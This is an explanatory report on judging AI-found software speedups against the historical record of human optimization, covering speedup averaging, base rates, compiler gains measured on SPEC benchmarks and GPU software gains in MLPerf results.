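# Judging AI-found software speedups against the record of human optimization

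## What is a software speedup, and what would a base rate for it be?

Software optimization means changing a program so that it does the same job in less time. Engineers have done this since the first computers, and AI systems now do it too. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 coding agents (language models with tools to edit, build and run code) eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs. One agent made 23 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast, more than any other agent, and all 23 still passed the correctness checks.

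A speedup figure alone does not show whether the result is remarkable. A competent engineer may be able to double the speed of an untuned program in an afternoon, but doubling the speed of another program may be something specialists have tried and failed to do for years. Judging a new claim therefore requires a record of what people have achieved on the same kind of software, and attention to how speed was measured in both.

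### Where programs lose time

Most of that record concerns four kinds of software. One is the compiler, which translates programmers' source code into instructions for a processor. The same source code has many correct translations, and some run much more slowly than others. A compiled program wastes time when it calculates a result that nothing uses, fetches a value from memory that the processor already holds, or handles numbers one at a time on a chip that can handle eight at once.

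A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. AI models run as long sequences of kernels. A graphics processor can often calculate faster than its memory can deliver data, so a poor kernel leaves the arithmetic units idle. One kernel may also write an intermediate result to memory that the next kernel immediately reads back. Engineers avoid this by merging the two kernels, which they call fusion. Good kernels can take years to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of Transformer models, appeared five years after the Transformer itself, and that adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took until two years after the chips' release.

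An operating-system kernel is the core of an operating system such as Linux, and shares only its name with a GPU kernel. It divides processor time, memory and access to files and networks among the programs on a machine. It loses time by switching between programs too often, copying data needlessly and making programs queue for the same resource. A driver lets the operating system and applications use a hardware device by turning their requests into the device's own commands. A slow driver sends those commands in many small batches, or keeps the processor waiting for the device when it could do other work.

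A single workload may pass through all four, so a speedup in one reduces the total running time only in proportion to the time the workload spends there.

### Speedup, baseline and headroom

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same task. A job that took ten minutes and now takes five has a speedup of 2x; 1x means no change, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. A speedup of S saves 1 − 1/S of the original time, so 1.25x saves 20%, 2x saves 50%, 10x saves 90% and 20x saves 95%. Percentages are easy to misread. In an example from *Performance*, a lecture by Martin, one program takes 350 cycles and another takes 200. The second is 1.75x as fast, which people also call "75% faster", but it takes only 43% less time.

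The baseline is the program, settings and hardware against which someone measures a speedup. A newer machine makes old code faster, so the useful figure for software work is the same-hardware gain, meaning the speedup on an unchanged machine. Settings can matter nearly as much. Liu and colleagues changed only the build and run-time settings of one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, and its speed ranged from 0.29x to 2.12x of the baseline. The reference program also changes over time. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, gives the example of a kernel that scores 2x against last quarter's software but only 1.4x against its faster successor. Weak baselines are one of the main reasons measured speedups exceed real ones.

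The possible speedup depends on the headroom, the gap between a program's present speed and the fastest the hardware allows. Engineers can estimate that limit for GPU kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations a task requires and the bytes it must move, and divides each by the chip's peak rate. The longer of the two times is a floor on the running time, though real chips may not quite reach it. Among the AI-written kernels tested, speedup over PyTorch, the standard software library for AI models, had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to this floor (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be 10x faster than PyTorch and still be more than 10x slower than the limit. A big speedup may therefore mostly reflect a slow starting point, while a 1.05x speedup on a kernel already within a tenth of the limit may be harder to achieve.

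### Averaging speedups

Benchmarks contain many programs, so their speedups have to be combined into one number. Suppose three programs speed up by 1.1x, 1.2x and 10x. Their arithmetic mean is 4.1x, which isn't close to any of the three speedups. Without the 10x outlier, the mean would be only 1.15x. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n speedups, which here is the cube root of 1.1 × 1.2 × 10, or about 2.4x. The outlier still raises the geometric mean, but by much less.

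The geometric mean resists outliers, but a better reason to use it is that swapping the old and new versions can't make both look faster. Suppose one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast. The arithmetic mean of 2x and 0.5x is 1.25x, an apparent gain. If the versions are swapped, the two ratios trade places and the mean is still 1.25x, so each version looks faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1x in both directions. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean for this reason, and Fleming and Wallace made the standard case for it in computer performance in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986).

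The drawback of the geometric mean is that it doesn't track total running time. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and computer B runs them in 10 and 100 seconds. They tie by geometric mean, but B is 9.1 times as fast by total time. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* notes that the total times would be equal only if users ran the short program 100 times as often as the long one. It recommends measuring a real workload and weighting the programs by how often they run. The choice of method can change the result. In an example from *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), the timings of four benchmarks give a speedup of 2.6x by arithmetic mean, no change by geometric mean and 1.6x by total time.

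*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends the geometric mean of the speedups when an equal percentage gain on any program counts equally, and the total time when the goal is to finish a particular set of jobs sooner. The geometric mean suits a historical record, which pools programs of unrelated lengths, while a company that pays for one fixed workload should look at the total. Nematallah also found that most papers at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not specify which average they used, so readers often have to guess.

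Which model ranks first in *Accelerate Bench* also depends on the measure used. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved more of the running time on average, 67.4% against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94x against 3.83x, even though the provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which counted as no gain. Time saved levels off at high speedups (going from 10x to 20x adds five percentage points), but the geometric mean does not.

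### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate here is the distribution of speedups that a given kind of optimization work has produced in the past, over a stated time and effort. It comes from a reference class, which is the set of past cases similar enough to the claimed speedup to compare with it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that forecasters go wrong largely because they neglect how similar ventures turned out. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), describes the remedy, reference class forecasting, in which a planner collects similar past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects. *Delusion and Deception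 in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the class should include unsuccessful projects. Those are harder to find for software than for dams, because a dam that overruns its budget leaves records, while an engineer who spends a week on a loop and gains nothing usually throws the change away. Release notes list the changes that worked, so a base rate drawn from them will be too high.

The same work says that picking the reference class "involves both art and science". For example, Liu and colleagues adapted the 32 programs in *Accelerate Bench* from supercomputing competitions, so the teams that entered those competitions are one natural class. But their results do not carry over directly, because the original problems ran for hours on clusters, while the adapted versions run on a single machine with smaller inputs. Another possible class is the long-term maintainers of the same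 applications, who start from code they have already tuned. A 2x gain might be ordinary for the competition teams but extraordinary for the maintainers.

A usable base rate has to state the size of the gains, the time they took, the effort behind them, and how well tuned the code already was. It should cover the whole spread of gains, not just the best case. In *Accelerate Bench*, the fourteen agents below the top two produced 412 correct programs, and 125 of those fell short of a 1.25x speedup. Time and effort should be stated separately because roughly the same effort can take a hundred engineers one month or one engineer eight years, and because many copies of an AI agent can run side by side. Prior tuning is the easiest of the four to leave out and probably matters most, since it largely determines how much faster the code can still get.

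The base rate should show how unusual a speedup would be if people had produced it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that forecasts from past cases can miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and AI optimization could be such a case. This limitation matters little for judging a claim, because the base rate does not have to predict what an AI system will do. A result beyond anything in a fair reference class would be remarkable by the standard of human work.

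### Putting gains on a yearly scale

Past gains took anywhere from a quarter to several decades, so comparing them requires a common unit. A speedup of S made in m months corresponds to an annual rate of S^(12/m). A 2x speedup in ten years is 2^(12/120), or about 1.07x a year, which averages a gain that was actually achieved. For periods shorter than a year, though, the annual rate is a forecast. Converting a 1.3x speedup in three months to 1.3^4, or about 2.9x a year, assumes that the next three quarters will be just as good.

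We can't assume that pace will continue, because engineers tend to make the easy improvements first and the hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. At that pace, a kernel that starts 3x short of the hardware limit would reach it in about 13 months, while five years of such gains would require a 190x speedup. Finance has a rule against the same kind of extrapolation. An archived answer in GIPS Standards' *Q & A Database*, which interprets a code of conduct for investment firms, applies it to a firm that earned 14.6% in its first ten months. The firm could not annualize that return to nearly 18% and had to present it as a part-year result.

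Over short periods, a small uncertainty about dates can also change the yearly rate considerably. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that the training speed of one large model on NVIDIA's GB300 chips rose about 1.5x between November 2025 and June 2026. The article counts this as six months, which gives 2.3x a year, but counting it as seven gives 2.0x. Any yearly figure derived this way should appear alongside the measured 1.5x.

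### Measured gains and asymptotic gains

Everything so far concerns programs that somebody ran and timed. Computer scientists also call one algorithm asymptotically faster than another if its number of steps grows more slowly as the input gets larger. Such results leave out constant factors and assume no particular machine, so they give no measured speedup until someone fixes an input size and times both versions.

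A result from October 2026 shows how much the two can differ. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n³, and decades of research had not lowered the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered it to 2.9995 with an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. The result is very important for theory because it refuted a hypothesis that researchers had used to argue that many other problems are hard.

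The ratio of n³ to n^2.9995 is n^0.0005, which is about 1.007 for a network of a million points. If each step of the new method took just 1% longer than a step of the old one, the new method would be slower at that size. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form. Even with equal constants, the new method would not be twice as fast until n had 603 digits.

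Other asymptotic gains are huge in practice. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, needs about n log n steps, while the method it replaced needs about n². For a million data points, that is a reduction by a factor of roughly 50,000, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than tuning the old method could be expected to achieve.

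## How much faster do new compilers make the same programs?

The speedup from a compiler update is unusually easy to separate from hardware improvements, because engineers can compile the same source code with an old and a new version and time both results on one machine. The speedup also reaches every program recompiled with the new version, so a compiler that makes all software 2% faster may save more computing time than an engineer who doubles the speed of one application.

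### Proebsting's Law and Scott's test

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, observed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 3.9% a year. He was alluding to Moore's Law, which people often quote as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. Proebsting suggested that programming language researchers should perhaps work less on optimization and more on making programmers productive.

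*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains the reasoning behind the law. The ratio of a program's running time when compiled without optimization to its running time when compiled with it should capture everything that optimization contributes. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about 4 and about 36 years of compiler research. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so each took 18 years. Nobody had measured the ratio, and according to Scott, the two constants served to produce an answer of 18. A ratio of 3 would have given a doubling time of 23 years, and a ratio of 8 would have given 12.

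Scott then ran the experiment on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. The test programs came from SPEC95, a collection of benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) that the industry uses to compare processors. Scott took the optimized scores from the manufacturer's best reported results, reasoning that a manufacturer would choose the compiler options that made its machine look fastest. To get the unoptimized scores, Scott compiled the programs with optimization off and averaged three runs.

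On eight integer programs, including a Go player, a compression tool and a Perl interpreter, optimization made the code 3.3x as fast on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 and a range of 2.4x to 5.0x. On nine floating-point programs, mostly scientific simulations, the average was 8.1x, with a standard deviation of 5.4 and a range of 3.5x to 17.3x. Scott dated the start of compiler research to 1955 and spread the gains over 45 years, which gave 2.8% a year for integer programs and 4.9% for floating-point ones. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year.

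Scott's arithmetic is slightly off. Over 45 years, the 3.3x gain for integer programs is 2.7% a year, and the 8.1x gain for floating-point programs is 4.8%. Scott also reports that floating-point speed doubled every 16 years, but an 8.1x gain means it doubled about every 15. Both averages are arithmetic means, and two programs with ratios near 17 raise the floating-point one. The geometric mean of the nine floating-point ratios is 6.9x, or 4.4% a year, which does correspond to a doubling every 16 years. Integer speed doubled about every 26 years, which is slower than Proebsting's Law predicts.

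A bigger problem is that switching optimization off does not recreate the compiler of 1955. Scott points out that the Digital compiler, even at its lowest setting, cleaned up short runs of instructions and chose among instructions by their cost. Its "unoptimized" code was therefore better than the earliest compilers could produce, which makes the measured ratio too small. Other errors make it too large. IBM's first FORTRAN compiler already optimized its output in 1957, while modern compilers with optimization off usually keep every variable in memory to make debugging easier, so the old compiler's best code could be faster than a modern compiler's unoptimized code. For the floating-point programs, Scott also took the unoptimized code from GNU Fortran and the optimized scores from the manufacturer, so some of the 8.1x may be the difference between the two products.

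The ratio also doesn't show when the gains arrived. If compiler writers had found most of the 3.3x by 1980, the average of 2.7% a year would overstate their yearly gains in 2000. Measuring the recent rate requires running an old compiler.

### Old compilers against new ones

Kapoulkine (2022), in a post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, compared versions 2.7 and 11 of LLVM, an open-source set of compiler tools. Version 2.7 dates from April 2010, and version 11 came out about ten and a half years later. Proebsting's Law predicts a 1.5x speedup over that interval. Kapoulkine compiled meshoptimizer, a library that processes 3D models, with both versions and timed 12 of its algorithms on the same machine.

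Ten algorithms became faster, with running time falling by up to 26%, and two became 4% to 5% slower. The geometric mean of the 12 speedups is 1.13x, or 1.2% a year. At that rate, a program's speed would double in about 60 years. Kapoulkine describes the typical result as 10–20% faster, which is 0.9% to 1.8% a year, and proposes, half in jest, a law that compilers double computing power every 50 years. The newer compiler also took 2.2 times as long to compile the library at the usual optimization levels. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) reports that compile times also rose steadily from version 5 to version 14 of GCC, the other main open-source compiler, while the compiled programs became faster.

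Kapoulkine calls the comparison unscientific. It covers only one library, which Kapoulkine had already tuned by hand with profilers, leaving either compiler little room to speed it up. The result may therefore apply more to expert code than to ordinary code. Tuning may not be the whole explanation, though. Unlike LLVM 2.7, LLVM 11 could automatically convert loops to process several numbers at once, a technique called vectorization. Yet it failed to vectorize any of the four simple filters that Kapoulkine tried, even though such loops should suit vectorization.

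GCC's progress in the 2000s was similarly slow. Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* analyzes one engineer's timings of the SPEC2000 programs, compiled with nine releases from 2003 to 2010 and run on the same Pentium 4 machine. The releases came roughly a year apart. Integer programs gained about 0.6% per release as 32-bit code and 1.4% as 64-bit code. Floating-point programs written in C gained 1.4% per release as 64-bit code. They gained 12% per release as 32-bit code, but that estimate has a large uncertainty and is based on only four programs.

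Such figures may understate what compilers can do, for two reasons. GCC's developers had used the SPEC programs as test cases for years, so they had probably already found most of the improvements they could find that way. A reader of the article also objected that generating code for an old Pentium 4 kept later releases from using newer instructions.

### GCC and LLVM releases since 2023

In May 2026, SPEC replaced its 2017 collection with SPEC CPU2026, a new set of 52 benchmarks. In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) compiled both collections with GCC 13 and GCC 15, which are two yearly releases apart, and ran them on nine machines. On the 2017 programs, the newer compiler made integer code 1.04x as fast but slowed floating-point code slightly, to 0.99x. On the 2026 programs, the speedups were 1.08x for integer code and 1.05x for floating-point code. Li and colleagues suggest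 that a decade of compiler work on the 2017 collection had used up the room for improvement, and that the new programs restore it.

ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares LLVM 20 and 22 on three machines. The geometric-mean gains were 1.5% to 4.0% on an Intel system, 2.2% to 5.7% on an AMD system and 5.9% to 7.9% on an NVIDIA system, depending on the type of program and whether the test used one core or all of them. The two versions first appeared about a year apart, so these figures can also serve as annual rates.

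*SPEC CPU 2026 Rate* (jia.je), on a blog about processor performance, gives scores for several versions of both compilers on one Intel desktop chip. From GCC 14 to GCC 16, integer programs became 4.7% faster and floating-point programs 3.8% faster. The GCC developers (2026) announced version 16.1 on 30 April 2026, two years after version 14, so the gains were 2.3% and 1.9% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came with GCC 15, while GCC 16 made integer programs 0.6% faster and floating-point programs 0.3% slower.

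These rates are higher than Kapoulkine's, and some are higher than Proebsting's. But an average is a poor summary of compiler gains, because most programs gain almost nothing and a few gain a lot.

### A few programs account for most of the gain

Between LLVM 20 and LLVM 22, the 14 integer programs in jia.je's scores gained 5.6% by geometric mean. Most of that gain came from sealcrypto, an encryption benchmark that became 2.05x as fast. The other 13 programs gained 0.4% on average, and the median program gained 0.5%. ServeTheHome found the same pattern, with sealcrypto 63% faster on the Intel system, 90% on the AMD system and 129% on the NVIDIA system. On the NVIDIA system, sealcrypto's gain alone would raise the geometric mean of the 14 programs by 6.1%, and the overall integer gain was 5.9% on one core and 6.5% on all cores.

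Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the average. The floating-point results are also heavy-tailed. ServeTheHome measured a 110% speed gain for marian, a machine translation program, on the NVIDIA system and a 2% loss on the AMD system. In jia.je's results for GCC 14 and 16, marian became 1.57x as fast, while the other 11 floating-point programs showed no gain on average. Two of those 11 slowed to 0.84x and 0.89x of their earlier speed.

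Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) conducted the widest survey of individual programs in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*. They compiled all 52 benchmarks with GCC 13 and GCC 15 and ran them on an Intel server chip. For 43 of the 52, the number of instructions and the number completed per clock cycle each changed by less than 10%. With GCC 15, the other nine ran at 0.79 to 2.38 times their GCC 13 speed. A graph-search program slowed the most, taking 26% longer. Stockfish, a chess engine, sped up the most and needed only a fifth as many instructions.

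Stockfish may also explain part of the contrast that Li and colleagues drew between the two SPEC collections. A 2.38x speedup in Stockfish alone would raise the geometric mean of the 14 integer programs in the main 2026 set by 6.4%. The two studies used different machines and settings, so this figure cannot simply be subtracted from the 8% that Li and colleagues measured. Still, the 2026 collection may show more compiler progress largely because a few of its programs had unusually large room for improvement.

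ServeTheHome could not explain why sealcrypto improved so much, but jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) finds the cause in the compiled code. The program repeatedly multiplies two 64-bit numbers to get a 128-bit result. Its source code splits each number into halves, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. GCC translates those steps literally, while LLVM 22 recognizes the whole pattern and replaces it with the single instruction that Intel and AMD processors have for this multiplication. The program then executes 1.2 trillion instructions, compared with 3.1 trillion when compiled with GCC 14.

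Users of the real encryption library would see much less benefit, because its developers had already written a fast version of the multiplication using a compiler extension. SPEC removed that version so that the benchmark would treat all compilers and processors alike. LLVM 22 therefore recovered a speedup that the developers had already obtained by hand, and the slow baseline did not reflect the state of the art. SPEC also removed the special code that Stockfish's developers had written for many processors.

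Switching to a different compiler can change a program's speed as much as any of these upgrades. In jia.je's scores, sealcrypto runs 2.1x as fast when compiled with LLVM 22 as with GCC 16, while marian runs 2.2x as fast with GCC 16 as with LLVM 22. On average, the two compilers are within 1% of each other. An engineer who tried both on every program and kept the faster result would therefore sometimes report a twofold speedup without changing any of the program's code.

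The right base rate depends on whether a claim is about a whole collection of programs or just one. An AI system that made the median SPEC program 5% faster in a year through general compiler changes would far exceed these releases. On jia.je's integer programs, the median gain was about 0.5% for a year of LLVM and 1.1% a year for GCC. It would be much less surprising if an AI system doubled the speed of one program picked out from dozens, since at least one program doubled in speed in both the LLVM comparison and the GCC 13 to 15 comparison.

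### Gains that come only once

Compiler settings often matter more than compiler versions. On the same Intel desktop chip, jia.je raised the GCC 14 integer score by 12% with link-time optimization (which lets the compiler work across source files), a faster memory allocator, and a setting that permits every instruction the chip supports. The last setting alone raised the floating-point score by 23%. Both gains are several times what two years of GCC releases delivered. But the same instruction setting gained only 3% on an Apple M1, because compilers already use more of that chip's useful instructions by default.

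The differences are larger for single programs. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)*, switching from GCC 14 with default instructions to LLVM 22 with all instructions makes an image compressor 50% faster and a weather model 47% faster. Most of the difference comes from vectorization. Automated search could find such settings long before language models. Shape of Code cites work that used a genetic algorithm to choose GCC's options for each program and gained up to 13% over the standard optimization levels.

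Profile-guided optimization gives the compiler data on which side of a branch a program usually takes and which functions it calls most often. The compiler otherwise has to estimate this, because source code rarely shows it. In the traditional method, engineers build a version of the program that counts these events, run it on typical inputs, and compile again using the counts. The compiler can then place the common path in consecutive instructions and copy frequently called functions into the code that calls them.

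Many teams avoid the traditional method because it requires an extra build and typical inputs. *AutoFDO* (Chen, Li and Moseley, 2016) describes Google's alternative, which samples the processor's hardware counters while programs serve real users. It improved the paper's benchmarks by a geometric mean of 10.5% and achieved 85% of the traditional method's gain.

Post-link optimization applies the same idea to the finished program. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2019) describes a Facebook tool that rearranges compiled code so that frequently used instructions sit close together. The processor then spends less time waiting for instructions from memory. The tool made Facebook's data-center applications, which already used link-time optimization and a profile-based ordering of functions, up to 7.0% faster. It made the GCC and Clang compilers up to 52.1% faster than an ordinary build,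 but only up to 20.4% faster than a build that already used profiles and link-time optimization. The techniques overlap, so their separate gains can't be multiplied together.

Gains like AutoFDO's 10.5% come once, when a team adopts the tool, so converting them to annual rates would make no sense. They still belong in the baseline for any claimed new speedup, because any competent team could have had them already. Faults in the baseline compiler accounted for much of a misreported gain in the CPython interpreter, so that compiler also needs checking.

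### Annual rates and spread

The table converts the repeated gains to yearly rates. "Spread" gives the slowest and fastest result among individual programs. None of these comparisons counts the engineering hours that large communities of compiler developers spent to produce the gains.

| Comparison | Years | Average gain | Annual rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott: optimization on or off, integer | 45 | 3.3x | 2.7% | 2.4x to 5.0x |
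| Scott: optimization on or off, floating-point | 45 | 8.1x | 4.8% | 3.5x to 17.3x |
| Shape of Code: GCC 3.2 to 4.5, integer | 7 | 0.6% per release (32-bit), 1.4% (64-bit) | roughly 0.6% to 1.4% | some programs slower in some releases |
| Kapoulkine: LLVM 2.7 to 11, hand-tuned code | 10.5 | 1.13x | 1.2% | 0.95x to 1.36x |
| Li and colleagues: GCC 13 to 15, 2017 programs | 2 | 1.04x integer, 0.99x floating-point | 2.0%, −0.5% | not compared here |
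| Li and colleagues: GCC 13 to 15, 2026 programs | 2 | 1.08x integer, 1.05x floating-point | 3.9%, 2.5% | 0.79x to 2.38x in Lin and colleagues |
| jia.je: GCC 14 to 16, integer | 2 | 1.05x | 2.3% | 0.99x to 1.37x |
| jia.je: GCC 14 to 16, floating-point | 2 | 1.04x | 1.9% | 0.84x to 1.57x |
| ServeTheHome: LLVM 20 to 22, three machines | about 1 | 1.015x to 1.079x | 1.5% to 7.9% | about 0.97x to 2.29x |

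## How much do GPU libraries and kernels improve on unchanged chips?

When a new GPU goes on sale, its software is rarely finished. Over the following years, engineers at the manufacturer and elsewhere release faster kernels and better ways of dividing work among chips, and owners get the speedup by updating their software. These gains are often 20% to 50% in a year, much larger than those from compilers. They are also well recorded, because manufacturers compete on a public benchmark called MLPerf and enter the same chips in successive rounds.

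### How MLPerf works

MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has separate tests for training a model and for inference, which means running a finished one. Processing speed alone is a poor measure of training because some optimizations raise it but leave the model less accurate. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore fixes a model, a data set and a quality target for each test, and scores a system by how long it takes to reach the target. In the first round, for example, the image classifier ResNet-50 had to reach 74.9% accuracy.

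Training involves randomness, so MLPerf entrants submit five runs for vision tasks and ten for other tasks. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. This should keep 90% of entries from one system within 5% of each other for vision tasks and within 10% for other tasks, so a gain of a few percent on one test may be due to chance.

The inference tests also fix the model and the required accuracy, but for language models they usually measure how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a system produces per second. As AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) explains, entries in the "closed" division must follow a strict specification, while the "open" division allows changes to the model. If a company enters the same chip twice in the closed division, the task and the hardware stay the same, so software accounts for most of any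 difference.

MLPerf's first two training rounds were six months apart and used the same hardware. Mattson and colleagues found that the fastest 16-chip entries were on average 1.3x as fast in the second round, even though MLPerf had raised several quality targets. Part of the gain came from a rule change that allowed a better training algorithm for ResNet-50.

### GB300 inference from 2025 to 2026

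NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a system of 72 linked GPUs, first appeared in MLPerf in Inference v5.1 in September 2025. By v6.0, which NVIDIA counts as six months later, throughput per GPU on the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model had risen 2.77x in the server test and 1.68x in the offline test. On Llama 3.1 405B, an older and simpler design, the gains were 1.52x and 1.21x. Throughput per GPU is not an official MLPerf score. NVIDIA calculated it by dividing each system's throughput by its number of GPUs.

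The offline test supplies all the requests at once, so the system can process them in the most efficient order. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to respond to each one within a time limit. For DeepSeek-R1, server throughput rose from 50% of offline throughput in v5.1 to 82% in v6.0. The 2.77x server gain is therefore a 1.68x gain in offline speed multiplied by a 1.65x gain from losing less speed to the time limits. Most of the second gain cannot happen again, because going from 82% to 100% would add only 1.22x.

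NVIDIA credits the DeepSeek-R1 gains to faster kernels, kernel fusion and better balancing of attention work. Attention, which lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones, takes longer for long texts. If one GPU receives most of the long texts, the others have to wait, so spreading long texts evenly makes the whole system faster without changing any kernel.

The same software release included three other techniques that helped with a new test requiring faster responses. The software processed prompts and generated answers on separate GPUs, divided the model's parts among more GPUs, and guessed up to three further tokens at a time and checked them in parallel. NVIDIA does not list these techniques as causes of the 2.77x gain.

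The 2.77x figure also compares two companies' work. NVIDIA made the v5.1 entry, and Nebius, a cloud company that tuned NVIDIA's software further, made the faster v6.0 entry. NVIDIA's acknowledgments for the v6.0 results list 32 people and "many others", but not how long anyone worked. AI may also have done some of the work by then, since OpenAI's inference lead credits GPT-6 Astra with writing fast kernels for NVIDIA chips in Harris (2026), *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*.

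Some gains over the same six months were far smaller. The cloud company Lambda ran Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 GPUs, which belong to the same Blackwell generation as the GB300. Newer NVIDIA software raised throughput by up to 9% over Lenovo's entry, the best in v5.1 on the same hardware. Each GPU can run its own copy of this small model, so better coordination between GPUs could not help.

The next round, v6.1, came out in September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6x since v6.0. It gives only this maximum, so the typical gain is unclear.

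### Many small gains in training

In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that three months of software work had made GB300 chips 1.3x as fast at training DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1. Throughput rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, a 1.27x speedup. NVIDIA measured this with its publicly available training software, not by comparing two MLPerf rounds.

NVIDIA's list of optimizations for training DeepSeek-V3 in MLPerf Training v6.0 suggests where such gains come from. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The largest gains came from having GPUs exchange tokens while other calculations run (8%) and from removing the CPU from the training loop and fusing more kernels (together over 8%). Routing tokens to experts faster added 5%, and dividing the model's layers more evenly among groups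 of GPUs added 4%.

Multiplied together, these four gains come to 1.27x, the same as the three-month total. The match is probably a coincidence, because NVIDIA also moved the attention computation to MXFP8, an 8-bit number format, and gives no separate figure for that change. No single change accounts for most of the gain. A new kernel that by itself made DeepSeek-V3 training 1.3x as fast on these chips would match the combined work of several teams.

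One of the changes, removing the CPU from the loop and fusing kernels, had a far larger effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model. The model trained 93% faster. Previously, the CPU had to wait after each routing step for the number of tokens each expert had received before it could launch the next kernels. NVIDIA rewrote the kernels to read those counts directly from GPU memory, so the CPU could launch an entire training step as one prerecorded sequence, called a CUDA graph. A small model's kernels finish quickly, so its GPUs had probably spent much of their time waiting for the CPU.

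The gains of 8% from hiding communication and 4% from balancing layers have little to do with how fast individual kernels run. They belong in the base rate for a claim about a whole training system, but not for a claim about a matrix multiplication kernel on one GPU.

### Number formats

Using fewer bits per number lets a chip do more arithmetic per second and move less data. MLPerf counts the resulting speedup if the model still meets its quality target. On Llama 3.1 405B, training performance per Blackwell GPU rose 42% between the v5.0 and v5.1 rounds in 2025. NVIDIA switched to a 4-bit format called NVFP4 for v5.1, and its figure does not separate the format's effect from that of other software changes.

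NVIDIA's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* reports a 37% improvement in BERT training from an earlier format switch, made with a library that used 8-bit floating-point numbers on the H100, the first NVIDIA chip to support them. Engineers can repeat such a switch only a few times, because they have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4. The GB300's inference gains did not come from a format switch, since NVIDIA already used NVFP4 widely in the v5.1 debut.

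Industry-wide figures can also combine the effects of new hardware and number formats. AIwire reports that the best score on Llama 2 70B inference rose 3.3x in the year to April 2025 and the median score doubled, but those scores include new chips and 4-bit formats. The H100 alone gained 1.5x, and the H200, a version with more and faster memory, gained 1.6x.

### Do the gains shrink with age?

The A100, which entered MLPerf in July 2020, has the most detailed record. NVIDIA's table for Training v2.0 compares the chip's June 2022 results with its first results, and an earlier NVIDIA table gives its training times for v1.0, in June 2021. Together, the tables show how much of the gain came in each year.

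| Benchmark | When it joined MLPerf | First year on the A100 | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 2020 | 2.02x | 1.33x |
| DLRM (recommendation) | 2020 | 1.74x | 1.20x |
| Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 2018 | 1.64x | 1.22x |
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 2018 | 1.45x | 1.01x |
| MiniGo (playing Go) | 2018, revised 2020 | 1.11x | 1.05x |
| RNN-T (speech) | 2021 | not yet included | 1.35x |
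| 3D U-Net (medical images) | 2021 | not yet included | 1.35x |

All five benchmarks with two years of results gained less in the second year, when their geometric mean speedup fell from 1.56x to 1.16x. The age of the benchmark seems to matter as well as the age of the chip. RNN-T and 3D U-Net were new in the second year, and each gained 1.35x even though engineers had already spent a year improving the chip's software. That is more than any of the five older benchmarks gained that year, though BERT came close. Seven benchmarks are too few to separate the two effects precisely, but the largest gains came when both the chip and the benchmark were new.

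The decline was uneven, and a new idea can still produce a large gain on old code. The five older benchmarks gained 4% in the five months to v1.1, in December 2021, and 11% in the next seven months. BERT improved most in that second period, by 1.26x, partly because NVIDIA adopted another entrant's idea. BERT trains on samples of up to 512 tokens, but many texts are shorter, so the system wastes calculations on padding. Packing up to three texts into one sample reduced the waste and sped up training on 1,024 GPUs by 33%.

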